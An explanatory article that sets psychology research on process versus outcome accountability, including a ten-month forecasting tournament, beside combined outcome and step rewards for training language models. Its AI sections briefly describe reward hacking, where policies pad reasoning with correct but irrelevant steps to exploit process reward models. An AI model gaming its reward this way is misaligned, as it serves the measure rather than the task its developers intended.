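# Combining process and outcome accountability in people and in AI reward signals

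## What is a hybrid accountability regime, and what is a combined reward?

In a hybrid accountability regime, an evaluator judges people both on how they work and on the results they get. For example, a mathematics teacher might give marks for the working as well as the answer. Developers who train language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, can likewise score a model on its final answer, on the intermediate steps of its reasoning, or on both. A score based on both is called a combined reward.

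Psychologists and management researchers were studying human accountability regimes decades before reasoning models existed. Their findings could guide reward design, but only if whatever causes a regime's effect in people also operates in training. Judging that requires fairly exact definitions of both the human regimes and the rewards.

### Who answers to whom, and for what

In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter on managing intelligence analysts, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) treat accountability as a set of variables: who must answer to whom, for what, under what ground rules, and with what consequences for meeting or missing the standard. Each can vary separately. For example, an analyst may know her superior's opinions or have to guess them, and that superior may tolerate dissent or punish it. Such differences can change how she thinks, or they can change what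 she writes without changing her private opinion.

Process and outcome accountability differ in what people must answer for. An evaluator judges only how a person reached a decision under process accountability, and only the decision's result under outcome accountability. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) illustrates the difference with three examples. A public school can judge teachers on their lesson plans and the clarity of their delivery, or on their pupils' test scores. A company that wants fair hiring can check how carefully its managers base decisions on job-relevant evidence, or it can count the minority employees they hire and promote. An intelligence agency can look at how rigorously an analyst weighs evidence, or at how often her predictions come true.

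Patil and colleagues regard most working systems as hybrids that lean toward either process or outcome accountability, with weights that vary by task and context. One example is the set of standards for American intelligence analysts in a 2007 directive. Seven of the eight standards concern matters such as describing sources properly, expressing uncertainty, considering alternatives and arguing logically. The last is accuracy, with the caveat that analysts can only be as accurate as the available information allows. Tetlock and Mellers read the list as emphasizing process, and it is hard to read it otherwise.

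Process rules also differ in how tightly they bind. The tightest, such as those on an assembly line, prescribe every step of the job. Under the loosest, a person knows only that she will have to justify herself to an audience whose preferences she does not know. Guidelines for a physician examining an unfamiliar patient fall in between, since they direct her attention without dictating her conclusion.

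A regime's position on this range probably matters as much as its label. Patil and colleagues point out that most laboratory experiments on process accountability sat at the loose end, where participants did not know which procedures their evaluators thought good. People who don't know this tend to look for the most broadly defensible way of deciding, which makes their thinking more systematic and even-handed. In an organisation with a well-known house procedure, the easiest defence is to follow that procedure, whether or not it is good. Two regimes with the same name can therefore affect people in opposite ways, so a finding from one is weak evidence about the other.

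### How a reward trains a language model

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a scoring procedure turns the attempt into a number, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy because it acts as a rule for choosing what to write or do next, given the task and the text so far. One complete attempt by the policy is called a rollout.

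An outcome reward is a training score based only on the final answer or finished product. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), an experiment with a small model on mathematics problems, uses a reward of 1 if the model's final number matches the reference solution to within a hundred-thousandth, and 0 otherwise. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, meaning rewards that a program can check.) For computer code, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) gives the example of a reward equal to the share of automatic tests that the program passes.

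A step reward, or process reward, is a training score for an intermediate step of a model's reasoning or action. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* combines these scores into the proportion of steps in the rollout that are correct. Human markers are too slow and expensive to check every step of every rollout, so developers often train another model, called a process reward model, to score the steps.

Process reward models differ in what they predict. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), separates models that estimate whether a step is correct in itself from those that estimate how much the step contributes to reaching the right final answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines the step reward only as the probability that the solution so far will end in a correct answer. A step reward defined this way does not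 correspond to process accountability in the strict sense, which disregards results. It is closer to the judgment of a supervisor who checks every hour whether the job is likely to succeed. A dubious step that usually leads to the right answer would score higher than a sound step in a hopeless attempt.

The two sources of reward also differ in how far a developer can trust them. *VeriGate* (2026) describes outcome rewards as reliable and hard to exploit if the checker is sound, but sparse, because a single score at the end doesn't show which steps helped. Process reward models give more frequent feedback, but they are learned approximations with their own biases. This makes them vulnerable to reward hacking, in which the policy raises the measured reward in ways that don't serve the reward's purpose.

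Two studies of mathematical reasoning made step rewards prominent. In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues compared feedback on steps with feedback on final answers. In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI released PRM800K, a large collection of labels for individual steps, and reported gains from supervising them. Laboratories appear to have since taken different approaches. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, the Chinese company DeepSeek used only outcome rewards for its reasoning model R1, while the belief that OpenAI added process reward models when it trained o1 and o3 is an inference from its published research, since the company has not disclosed how it trained them.

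A reward by itself does not determine how training changes the policy. What counts is the advantage, a measure of how much better a rollout or step scored than comparable ones. In a widely used method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, the policy makes several attempts at the same task. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread:

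A = (R − group average) / group standard deviation

Bista gives the example of a group of four attempts with rewards of 1, 0, 0.5 and 1. The average is 0.625 and the standard deviation about 0.41, so the two correct attempts each get an advantage of about +0.91, the failure gets −1.51 and the half-right attempt −0.30. Training makes the half-right attempt slightly less likely, although it earned half the available reward. If the other three attempts had scored 0, the same 0.5 would have been the best score in the group, and training would have reinforced it. This is grading on a curve, with a separate curve for every task. One benefit is that a hard problem does not count against every attempt at it. Adding ten points to all four rewards would also leave their advantages unchanged.

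### Three ways to combine two measures

The general formula for a combined reward is

R = R_out + λR_proc

where R_out is the outcome reward, R_proc is the process score for the whole rollout, and λ (lambda) is the process weight, the number that multiplies the process score before the two are added. With λ at zero the formula reduces to a pure outcome reward. As λ grows, the process score dominates.

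Papers write the formula in different ways, so the same λ can mean different weightings. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* uses λR_proc + (1 − λ)R_out and tries λ at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Dividing by 1 − λ turns these into process weights of 9, 1 and about 0.11 in the general formula. A common multiplier doesn't change the GRPO advantage, so the two versions give the same training signal when their weights correspond. Equal weights give two scores equal influence only if the scores vary by similar amounts. This matters for a ten-month forecasting tournament in which the organisers told one group of forecasters that accuracy and method would count equally, which suggests λ = 1.

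Economists write pay in much the same form. In the model that Tetlock and Mellers borrow from them, a worker's output y is her effort plus luck, and her wage is w = s + by, where s is a fixed salary and b is the bonus for each unit of output. Pure process accountability sets b to zero. A hybrid contract could add a payment cm, where m is a measure of her method and c is the rate paid for it, so that w = s + by + cm. Dropping the salary and dividing by b gives the combined reward, with λ equal to c/b.

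The formula as it stands is a weighted sum, so a high score on one measure can make up for a low score on the other. In a university course that adds an essay mark to an exam mark, for example, a student who does poorly on the exam can still pass if her essays are good enough.

A gate requires a pass on one test before the other measure counts. In Britain, learner drivers must pass a theory test before they can take the practical one, however well they drive. Banks have a rougher version in their guidelines on risk-adjusted return on capital (RAROC). Traders can profit a lot by being right within the firm's risk limits, but Tetlock and Mellers note that those who break the limits can lose their jobs, even for making too much money.

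AI rewards also use gates, often in the reverse order. At the bank, profit earns a reward only if the method was acceptable. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trains a model to judge other models' answers and write a critique supporting its verdict. The reward is −1 if the output has an invalid format, 0 if the verdict is wrong, and 1 + λR_proc if the verdict is right, where R_proc draws on human-written critiques. Good method therefore earns extra only when the result is correct.

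Four invented rollouts on one problem show how much the way of combining process and outcome scores affects the reward. With the gate in the last column, the process score counts only when the answer is right.

| Rollout | Answer | R_out | R_proc | Sum, λ = 0.5 | Sum, λ = 3 | Gate, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 1 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| B | right | 1 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
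| C | wrong | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 0 |
| D | wrong | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 |

When the process weight λ is small, the weighted sum scores both right answers above both wrong ones. Once λ exceeds 2.5, rollout C, which has tidy steps but a wrong answer, scores higher than rollout B, which reached the right answer by a messier route. The gate prevents this reversal at any positive λ, but it also gives C and D the same score, so C gets no credit for its better steps.

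In the remaining form, the weight changes over time. A cookery teacher may mark beginners mostly on whether they follow the recipe and, by the end of the course, mostly on the dish. In the formula, the developer raises or lowers λ as training proceeds. Tetlock and Mellers allow for something similar in organisations, where managers adjust the weights so that process counts for more in some settings and outcome in others, though these adjustments depend on the needs of the task rather than the learner's progress.

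### Matching the parts

The parts of the two systems correspond fairly well. The policy takes the place of the analyst or the teacher. The evaluator is an answer checker, a process reward model, or both, and its scoring rule is the standard. The consequence, which for a person might be pay, promotion or embarrassment, is a change to the policy's parameters that makes some behaviours more likely and others less likely.

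This match is a hypothesis, and each finding about people needs its own test, because similar behaviour can have different causes. Padding, which is activity that raises the process score without improving the result, occurs in both people and AI policies. Tetlock and Mellers warn that process accountability can become a ritual in which analysts spend their effort convincing superiors of their rigour. Liu and colleagues describe policies that exploit step rewards by producing excess reasoning steps that are correct but irrelevant. Nothing in the training process requires a wish to impress anybody, but in both cases the measure rewards activity that is easier to produce than results. Fixing the measure therefore has a fair chance of working in both cases, while relieving people of the need to impress their superiors has no clear application to a policy.

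According to Patil and colleagues, experimental psychologists have suggested that process accountability helps people partly by calming them, because they know they are safe as long as they use defensible procedures, whatever the result. In the wage formula, the fixed salary provides this reassurance, and economists expect workers to value it more as luck plays a larger part in their results. GRPO has no counterpart to the fixed salary, since a constant added to every rollout's reward disappears when the program subtracts the group average. A step reward therefore has no obvious way to reproduce the benefit of process accountability if that benefit comes from reassurance, but it might well do so if the benefit comes from information about which steps are worth taking. An experiment could test this by varying how informative the step scores are while keeping the rest of the training the same.

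## What do process and outcome accountability each do to people's judgment?

Experiments comparing the two have mostly favoured process accountability. A 2014 chapter by Patil and colleagues lists studies in which people who had to explain their method searched for information more thoroughly, put less money into failing projects and gave better-calibrated probabilities, meaning that events they called 70 per cent likely happened closer to 70 per cent of the time. Later writers treat two of these experiments, both from the 1990s, as classics. One concerns sunk costs and the other the use of evidence, but the sunk-cost result has not held up well.

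### Throwing good money after bad

Escalating commitment is the tendency to keep investing in a failing project. In the usual experiment, a student playing an executive chooses a strategy and invests in it, learns that it is doing badly, then decides how much more to invest. In *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*, Pala, Vriens and Vennix ran a version about a supermarket chain. Students without help with the decision committed about €774,000 of a possible €1 million at first, and still committed about €624,000 after the bad news.

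*Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared six techniques for getting people to cut their losses, including two forms of accountability. One group learned that evaluators would judge the effectiveness of their decision process, and another that evaluators would judge the effectiveness of their initial investment. According to Pala and colleagues' summary, the process instruction reduced investment after bad news and the outcome instruction increased it.

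Of the other techniques, making failure less threatening also reduced investment, but telling people to write out the advantages and disadvantages of each option did not. These results fit the idea that people escalate to justify their first choice, and that process accountability helps by making a bad result less shameful, better than the idea that it makes people analyse more carefully. But setting a minimum target in advance, with a change of policy if the project missed it, also worked. This complicates the explanation, because a missed target gives people clear information about when to stop.

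Tetlock and Mellers see the same danger for intelligence analysts under outcome accountability. An analyst whose forecast is going wrong may defend it as basically right but early, and become more attached to it.

The original finding now looks doubtful. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study, which it classes as failed. In that attempt, published in 2021, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues kept their materials and procedure as close to the original as they could, but found no effect. They then ran a second experiment with stronger accountability instructions and more participants, and again found no effect. They had originally hoped to learn how the two kinds of accountability work in combination.

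Expecting to explain a decision may help people abandon bad projects. Moser, Wolff and Kraft (2013), in *The de-escalation of commitment*, found that people escalated their commitment less when they knew before deciding that they would answer to an audience they did not know. The evidence that the explanation has to be about method is much weaker.

### Using the evidence

In the other classic experiment, by Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates (1996), participants chose jurors for a fictional court case using information about each candidate. According to *What I do or how I do it* (2021), a paper on accountability and the willingness to try new methods, participants under process accountability anticipated criticism of their reasoning and made more use of the information. This made their choices more accurate, but only when the information was relevant to the case. A 2002 experiment by Brtek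 and Motowidlo gave a similar result without that restriction. Participants watched recorded job interviews and predicted how well the candidates would perform, and those who expected to explain their method were more systematic and more accurate than those who were accountable for the result.

The restriction in the jury experiment matters because diligence helps only if there is something useful to find. Tetlock and Mellers cite a 1989 experiment in which accountability made people easier to distract with cues that had little bearing on the question. When someone anxious about choosing jurors takes a candidate's hobbies into account, she is doing something close to padding, even if she sincerely wants to be thorough.

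The two regimes also differed in more than what people were judged on. Participants under process accountability usually expected an interview about how they had reached their decisions. Those under outcome accountability often expected only a bonus for accuracy and no conversation, as in the jury experiment. In their 2014 chapter, Patil and colleagues point out that people may take an interview as a sign that the researchers value their thinking, and a bare comparison with the right answer as a sign of indifference. Small changes in wording can send similar signals, such as when an experimenter asks a participant for help in understanding her views instead of telling her to defend them. Some of the benefit credited to process accountability may therefore come from respect, and an employer who monitors procedures because she distrusts her staff should not expect that part of the benefit.

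In these experiments, the standard was also clearer under outcome accountability. People often knew that the researchers would compare their answers with a statistical model or an expert's judgment. People under process accountability had to give reasons for their answers, but they mostly had to guess what a good method was.

### Which tasks benefit

Even in the laboratory, the advantage depends on the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which people judged something from several cues. In an elemental task, each cue affects the answer separately, as floor area and distance from a station each affect the price of a flat. In a configural task, the effect of one cue depends on the others, as when two drugs are safe separately but dangerous together.

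Process accountability consistently produced better judgments than outcome accountability in the elemental tasks, but the advantage did not extend to the configural ones. De Langhe and colleagues explain that process accountability improves analytical thinking, in which people work out how much each cue contributes. Elemental tasks need this kind of thinking, while configural tasks reward more holistic judgment, such as recognising that a case resembles an earlier one. In a 2014 chapter, Patil and colleagues describe the result more strongly, writing that outcome accountability improved performance on configural tasks. On either account, having to explain a method seems to help most when people can put the best method into words.

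Process accountability can also distort choices. The 2014 chapter cites a 2006 experiment by Slaughter, Bagger and Li in which it made people fall for decoys, which are inferior options included to make a similar but better option look attractive. A plausible explanation is that "better than the one next to it" is an easy reason to give an evaluator.

Other experiments found no effect. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) reported one such result in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*. An earlier report had found that accountability reduces loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. In *Does holding decision-makers accountable make them less loss averse?*, Rollwage, Häusser and Schulz-Hardt (2023) tested which kind of accountability was responsible, but neither kind made any difference in their two experiments.

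Sluga's 2021 dissertation, *Hour of Judgment*, still left open whether the differences between process and outcome accountability are robust or depend on conditions that researchers do not yet understand. Its experiments include a cue-learning study, puzzles that require a sudden insight, and loan officers' decisions. This range is useful because insight puzzles offer no procedure to follow, whereas lending usually does. Given the failed replications, process accountability probably has a modest effect that appears only in some tasks.

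### Conformity and deviation

Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017), in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, asked which mistakes each kind of accountability encourages, rather than which kind is better. A conformity error is sticking to a rule too closely, as when a doctor follows a guideline for a patient it plainly doesn't fit. A deviation error is straying too far from a rule, as when a doctor drops a sound guideline because her last patient did badly.

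The study used a multiple-cue probability-learning task, in which a participant sees several cues, predicts a number or an event, learns what happened, and repeats this many times. The cues are only partly reliable, so the quality of a prediction doesn't always match its result. When participants are also given a recommended rule for combining the cues, they have to decide on each trial whether to trust it. Process accountability led to more conformity errors, and outcome accountability led to more deviation errors.

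An invented example shows why each habit can be reasonable. Participants predict students' exam marks from their hours of study and their attendance, using a rule the experimenter gives them. Luck moves each mark up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points. One participant always follows the rule. Another starts from the rule but adds half the amount by which the rule missed last time. The table gives each participant's average squared error, first when the rule is correct and then after an easier exam raises every mark by 15 points.

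| Strategy | Rule correct | Rule 15 points too low |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the rule | 100 | 325 |
| Add half of the last miss | 125 | 181 |

When the rule is correct, the second participant is adjusting to luck and does worse. When the rule is out of date, the same adjustment removes much of the error. The more luck affects the results, the more wrong the rule has to be before adjusting helps: by about 6 points when luck has a standard deviation of 10 points, and by about 12 when it has a standard deviation of 20. This matches the conclusion of Patil, Tetlock and Mellers that the benefits of process accountability depend on how good the prescribed rule is and how unpredictable the results are. The arithmetic is the same for any predictor, so an AI policy rewarded for following an outdated procedure would lose accuracy in the same way.

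Two further studies in the paper looked at group norms, meaning members' expectations of one another. Self-focused norms, which direct members' attention to themselves, weakened the tendency of process accountability to produce excessive conformity. Other-focused norms, which direct attention to other people, weakened the tendency of outcome accountability to produce excessive deviation. Presumably people in a self-focused group have less reason to follow the standard procedure for safety, and people in an other-focused group are less willing to risk a method of their own. A group's culture can therefore reduce some of the errors that its formal accountability rules produce. This also makes results hard to transfer, since two firms with identical rules could see different errors.

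A 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen fits the same pattern. The experimenters gave participants a rule for a task with an element of chance, and those who were held accountable for their accuracy used the rule less. In the 2014 chapter, Patil and colleagues take this as a sign that outcome accountability can push people to look for something better than the established procedure. That search is valuable if a better method exists, but if the remaining errors are due to chance, it only leads people to deviate from the procedure.

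The pattern can also reverse. In the experiment reported in *What I do or how I do it*, business students ran a virtual lemonade stand for twenty rounds, choosing its location and colour, the price, and the amounts of sugar and lemon. A letter from the previous manager described settings that earned about 90 units of the game's currency and said he had never tried another location. Some students expected to justify their total profit, some their strategy, some both, and some neither. The researchers counted a round as exploration if a student moved the stand, or substantially changed the recipe or price after moving it.

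Across this experiment and two surveys of employees, process accountability was associated with more exploration and outcome accountability with less. In the cue-learning task, however, the people under process accountability were the ones who kept to the established method.

This is probably because the two tasks differ in which method is easiest to defend. The cue-learning task came with a prescribed rule, while the lemonade seller has no approved procedure. A seller who must explain their strategy would find it hard to justify copying the last manager, though copying him is a fairly safe way to make an acceptable profit. So neither process nor outcome accountability consistently makes people more cautious or more adventurous. To predict the error people will make, one has to know whether the safe choice is to follow a prescribed rule or to repeat what worked before.

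A weakness of the lemonade experiment is that its instructions made only a mild impression. Students rated, on a seven-point scale, whether they would have to justify their profits. Those who had been told they would averaged 3.3, and the others averaged 2.7. When students were asked whether they would have to justify their strategy, the averages were 3.9 and 3.0. Even the students who were held accountable averaged slightly below the midpoint.

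### Would judging both help?

If, as the cue-learning results suggest, process accountability makes people follow rules too faithfully and outcome accountability makes them abandon rules too easily, judging people on both might reduce both errors. A person who answers for results has a reason to notice when a rule stops working, and if she also answers for her method, she needs more than one bad result to justify dropping it.

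In the exam example, she might add the average of the rule's last ten misses to each prediction. Her average squared error would then be 110 whether the rule is correct or 15 points too low, once ten marks had come in since the change. She would lose a little accuracy when the rule is correct but avoid large errors when it is too low. A hybrid regime would be worth having if it led people to make this kind of adjustment.

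*What I do or how I do it* offers a different argument for a hybrid. Defending a result is a different task from defending a method, so a stock answer seldom works for both. The difficulty slows people down, which may make them drop the first solution that comes to mind and look at others. If a hybrid works as a compromise, people under it should explore more than people under one pure regime and less than people under the other, but if it works by interrupting habit, they could explore more than people under either.

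The paper's first survey, of 361 employees, favours interruption. Among people who felt strongly accountable for outcomes, process accountability had a clear positive link with exploration (slope 0.35). Among those who felt little outcome accountability, the slope was 0.07, too small to distinguish from zero. But the employees were describing their own jobs, and people whose jobs involve more exploration may have to explain themselves more. Across its three studies, the paper reports only partial support for the combined effect. Exploration is also not the same as good judgment, as the exam example shows with the participant who chased luck.

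There are serious reasons to expect a hybrid to fail. In their 2014 chapter, Patil and colleagues cite research on teams whose members earned both individual and group rewards. Members often responded to the conflict by focusing on one goal and neglecting the other, and performance suffered. An analyst held to both standards could likewise polish her reports and neglect accuracy, or pursue accuracy and write the justification afterwards. Competing goals can also cause what the researchers call "analysis-paralysis", in which people put off a decision because they cannot choose between the goals. Two standards may also add pressure, and if they conflict, the person may feel that no decision is safe.

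Patil and colleagues explain the two errors with construal level theory, which strengthens this worry. The theory holds that thinking about concrete means crowds out thinking about abstract ends, and the reverse. Process accountability would then make people lose sight of results because it makes them attend to method. If attention works like this, adding a second standard does not give people more attention. They have to switch between method and results, and may not do it well.

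Patil and colleagues suspect that people who feel trusted, competent and able to influence results will pay attention to both their methods and their results, even when their evaluator formally judges only one. If so, a firm could get some of the benefits of combining process and outcome accountability by changing how its managers treat people, without changing its formal standard. This is a hypothesis, but the findings on group norms make it more credible.

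The experiments cannot settle the matter because most leave out the conditions under which a hybrid should help or hurt. Participants typically work for a single session on a task that usually stays the same, so they have little time to discover that a procedure has become less effective or to learn which of two standards their evaluator cares about more. The experimenter also knows the best method, often because she wrote the equation that generates the answers, whereas a real organisation has to judge its staff by a procedure that may be mistaken. A fairer test would run for months on questions whose answers nobody knew in advance, as the ten-month forecasting tournament did.

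## What happened when forecasters were held to both process and accuracy?

*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in a ten-month forecasting tournament. It is still the main evidence on how holding people to both method and accuracy affects their accuracy. People who answered only for their method made the least accurate forecasts. People who answered for both were individually about as accurate as those who answered for accuracy alone, and their written explanations persuaded more readers.

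### The tournament and its three regimes

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, sponsored the tournament. According to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), five research programmes competed to produce the most accurate probability forecasts, and each could choose how to recruit forecasters and how to collect and combine their forecasts. Chang and colleagues worked in one of the five, the Good Judgment Project. In its fourth and final year, from August 2014 to June 2015, the project compared accountability regimes among its forecasters.

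Two of the researchers, Tetlock and Mellers, had a practical interest in the comparison. Their 2011 paper, *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, had argued that politicians blame agencies for missing a threat, then blame them for raising false alarms. An agency can respond by warning more often or less often, without getting better at telling real threats from imaginary ones. Tetlock and Mellers wanted agencies to measure the accuracy of their forecasts and use the results to find out which kinds of training, selection and working practice helped.

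The project asked 137 questions over the year, including whether Russia would officially annex more Ukrainian territory before 1 January 2015 and whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June. Forecasters gave probabilities and written reasons, and they could revise a forecast until the question closed. They did not have to answer every question.

The 1,850 participants were an unusual group. About 78 per cent were men, 69 per cent were American citizens, 94 per cent had a degree and 39 per cent had taken part the year before. All of them began with a 90-minute online course called CHAMPS KNOW, after the initials of its topics. It taught them to ask how often similar events had happened in the past, look for statistical models, adjust their forecasts for news and the passage of time, and review their mistakes. It also covered politics, including the aims of powerful people,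 the rules of important institutions and the influence of popular movements.

The researchers then randomly assigned the participants to three regimes. They told the outcome group (619 people) to be as accurate as possible by whatever method they liked. They told the process group (609 people) that only the quality of their method would count, so bad luck on a question could not hurt their scores. They told the hybrid group (622 people) that method and accuracy would count equally. About a third of each group worked alone, and the rest worked in teams of about 13 who could share forecasts and reasons. Working in teams did not significantly change the effects of the regimes.

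This version of process accountability was moderately tight. Forecasters knew which guidelines their evaluators thought were good, which participants in most laboratory experiments do not. They could still decide which guidelines suited a particular question.

The groups also received different feedback. The outcome group received an accuracy score whenever a question they had answered closed, which happened about three times a month. The process group received a process score every month, and the hybrid group received both. Everyone learned how the questions turned out, so the process group could roughly judge their accuracy, but they did not receive their accuracy scores until the season ended.

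### How the researchers scored accuracy

The accuracy score was the Brier score, the squared error of a probability forecast. It runs from 0, the best possible score, to 2, the worst. Suppose a forecaster says that an event is 75 per cent likely, which means that she gives a 25 per cent chance to its not happening. If the event happens, her score is

(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125

If it doesn't happen, her score is (0 − 0.75)² + (1 − 0.25)² = 1.125. Someone who always says 50 per cent gets 0.5 either way. Because the errors are squared, confident mistakes worsen the score sharply, and a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting the probability she believes.

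The researchers scored forecasters for each day that a question was open and averaged the daily scores. A forecaster who reached the right answer in the first week therefore did better than one who reached it the day before the question closed.

### How they scored method

The process score ran from 0 to 100 and had two equal parts. For the first part, the researchers looked through three years of tournament data for behaviours that went with accuracy, using a statistical technique that picks out the most predictive variables. They settled on four:

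- how many forecasts a person made per question
- how many links she included in her written reasons
- how many news stories she clicked on within the forecasting website
- how many explanations she wrote and marked as "key comments", meaning ones she thought particularly useful

For people in teams, they added measures of teamwork such as the number of replies to other members' comments.

The researchers took the logarithm of each count before combining them, so going from two forecasts to four added as much to the score as going from ten to twenty. Forecasters therefore gained less and less from volume. The lowest scorer received 0 and the highest 50. Forecasters knew roughly how the researchers calculated this part of the score, but not the exact behaviours or the formula.

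The remaining 50 points came from other forecasters' ratings of the key comments. The raters had taken the same course but belonged to a different part of the tournament, so they were not competing with the people they rated. They gave each comment one to five points for how much it helped them with their own forecasts and how insightfully it used the ideas from the course. They did not see who had written the comment or what probability the writer had given. Each comment had about 11 raters on average, and the researchers corrected for raters who were unusually harsh or generous. These ratings were new that year. Forecasters received examples of highly rated comments for the first three months and ratings of their own only later.

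Few employers could produce a process score as careful as this one. Its designers had evidence that the behaviours were associated with good results, made the formula hard to exploit and asked independent readers whether the explanations were useful. Yet some submissions look like padding. The researchers excluded key comments that contained only text from a drop-down menu, and found that one person had written about 60 per cent of the excluded comments.

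### Who was most accurate?

The researchers measured accuracy in two ways, which gave slightly different results for the hybrid group. In the pooled analysis, they averaged the forecasts of everyone in a group and scored the average as if it came from a single forecaster. The table shows the results over 135 questions. Its last column converts each score into the probability that a forecaster would have to assign to the correct answer on every two-option question to get the same score.

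| Regime | Pooled Brier score | Equivalent probability on the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.277 | 63% |
| Hybrid | 0.297 | 61% |
| Process | 0.330 | 59% |

The process group did significantly worse than both the outcome group, by 0.23 standard deviations, and the hybrid group, by 0.15. These differences are small, but an intelligence agency that makes thousands of forecasts might still care about them. Chang and colleagues do not report a direct test of the even smaller difference between the hybrid and outcome groups' season-long averages.

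The individual analysis compared the scores of single forecasters, adjusting for the difficulty of the questions each had chosen. On average, members of the process group scored 0.018 worse than members of the outcome group, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. Members of the hybrid group scored an average of 0.002 better than members of the outcome group, a negligible difference.

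The process group's disadvantage was about three times as large in the pooled analysis (0.053) as in the individual one (0.018). One possible reason is that its members' forecasts were more alike. Suppose an event happens after one person has given it a 90 per cent chance and another a 50 per cent chance. Their Brier scores are 0.02 and 0.5, an average of 0.26, but their average forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.18. Averaging helps only when forecasts differ, so if process accountability led people to reason in similar ways, their group would have gained less from pooling. Chang and colleagues did not test this, and some of the discrepancy could also arise because the two analyses weight questions differently.

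On this evidence, a manager who wants accurate individual analysts therefore has no reason to prefer outcome accountability to the hybrid, though one who averages all the analysts' forecasts might have a slight reason to. In the pooled results, the hybrid group was a little under two fifths of the way from the outcome group to the process group.

### How the gap changed over the year

Chang and colleagues had expected process accountability to help at first, because guidelines can protect beginners from common mistakes. Telling beginners only to be accurate doesn't show them how, and they quote an earlier comparison of this to shouting "get a hit" to a baseball player. They expected the outcome group to pull ahead later in the year as its members learned what worked, with the hybrid group somewhere in between.

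To test this, the researchers checked whether the gaps between groups were larger for questions that came late in the year, which would suggest that people were learning something general about forecasting. They also checked whether the gaps widened between the first and last days of a single question, which would suggest that one group was making better use of news about it.

They also used a second measure of accuracy, absolute distance, which adds up the errors without squaring them. The 75 per cent forecast in the earlier example would have an absolute distance of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 if the event happened. This measure favours extreme forecasts. Suppose a forecaster believes, correctly, that an event is 70 per cent likely. If she reports 70 per cent, her expected absolute distance is 0.84. If she exaggerates to 100 per cent, it falls to 0.60. The same exaggeration worsens her expected Brier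 score, raising it from 0.42 to 0.60.

The next table shows how far each group was behind the outcome group, based on sums of the estimates from the statistical models in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*. A negative number means the group was ahead. For the pooled forecasts, "start" is the first day of a question at the beginning of the year, and "end" is the last day of a question at the end of the year. For individuals, the columns compare the earliest questions with the latest, because the researchers had too little data to split each person's forecasts by day.

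| Analysis | Hybrid, start | Hybrid, end | Process, start | Process, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, Brier score | 0.007 | 0.037 | 0.021 | 0.075 |
| Pooled, absolute distance | −0.014 | 0.125 | −0.015 | 0.210 |
| Individual, Brier score | −0.003 | −0.001 | 0.001 | 0.042 |
| Individual, absolute distance | −0.004 | −0.004 | −0.008 | 0.047 |

The process group fell further behind in every row. Among individuals, it started the year even with the outcome group and finished about 0.04 worse on the Brier score. This widening gap is considerably more informative than the small average difference, because an experiment as short as a typical laboratory session would probably have shown no difference.

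The process group showed little sign of the early advantage the researchers had expected. Its pooled forecasts started slightly ahead on absolute distance but were behind on the Brier score from the beginning.

The hybrid group also fell behind in some analyses but not in others. Its individual members kept up with the outcome group all year on both the Brier score and absolute distance. Its pooled forecasts lost ground on both measures while each question was open, but they lost ground from early questions to late ones only on absolute distance. Absolute distance favours boldness, so the outcome group may have gained part of that lead by becoming more confident, and the Brier score is the better guide to whether its forecasts improved. The margins of error on the pooled estimates are very small, probably too small, because the model uses a separate score for every day and a group's forecast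 usually changes little from one day to the next.

### Whose explanations helped other people?

An accurate forecast is worth more to an organisation if the forecaster can pass on what she knows. The researchers could measure this because the raters were also forecasting on the same questions. A rater who changed her forecast after reading a comment could name that comment as the reason, and the researchers could then check whether the change had made her more accurate.

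They illustrate the procedure with a question about whether anyone would officially announce a no-fly zone over part of Syria. One forecaster puts the chance at 15 per cent and explains the military, economic and political obstacles. A rater who had said 30 per cent reads the explanation and lowers her own forecast to 15. No announcement came, so the change improves her Brier score for those days from 0.18 to 0.045.

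Comments from the process group led to a change in 10.6 per cent of readings, compared with 9.9 per cent for the hybrid group and 8.2 per cent for the outcome group. The process and hybrid groups' rates were both significantly higher than the outcome group's. Across all three groups, about 85 per cent of the changes were in the right direction, and the average gain in accuracy per change was about the same for each group. A thousand readings would therefore produce about 90 helpful changes with comments from the process group, 84 with comments from the hybrid group and 70 with comments from the outcome group.

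Process accountability made explanations more persuasive but did not make each change of mind more valuable. The hybrid group got about 70 per cent of the process group's advantage in persuasion, with no measurable loss of accuracy. For an organisation whose analysts read one another's work, this is probably the experiment's best argument for judging people on both process and accuracy.

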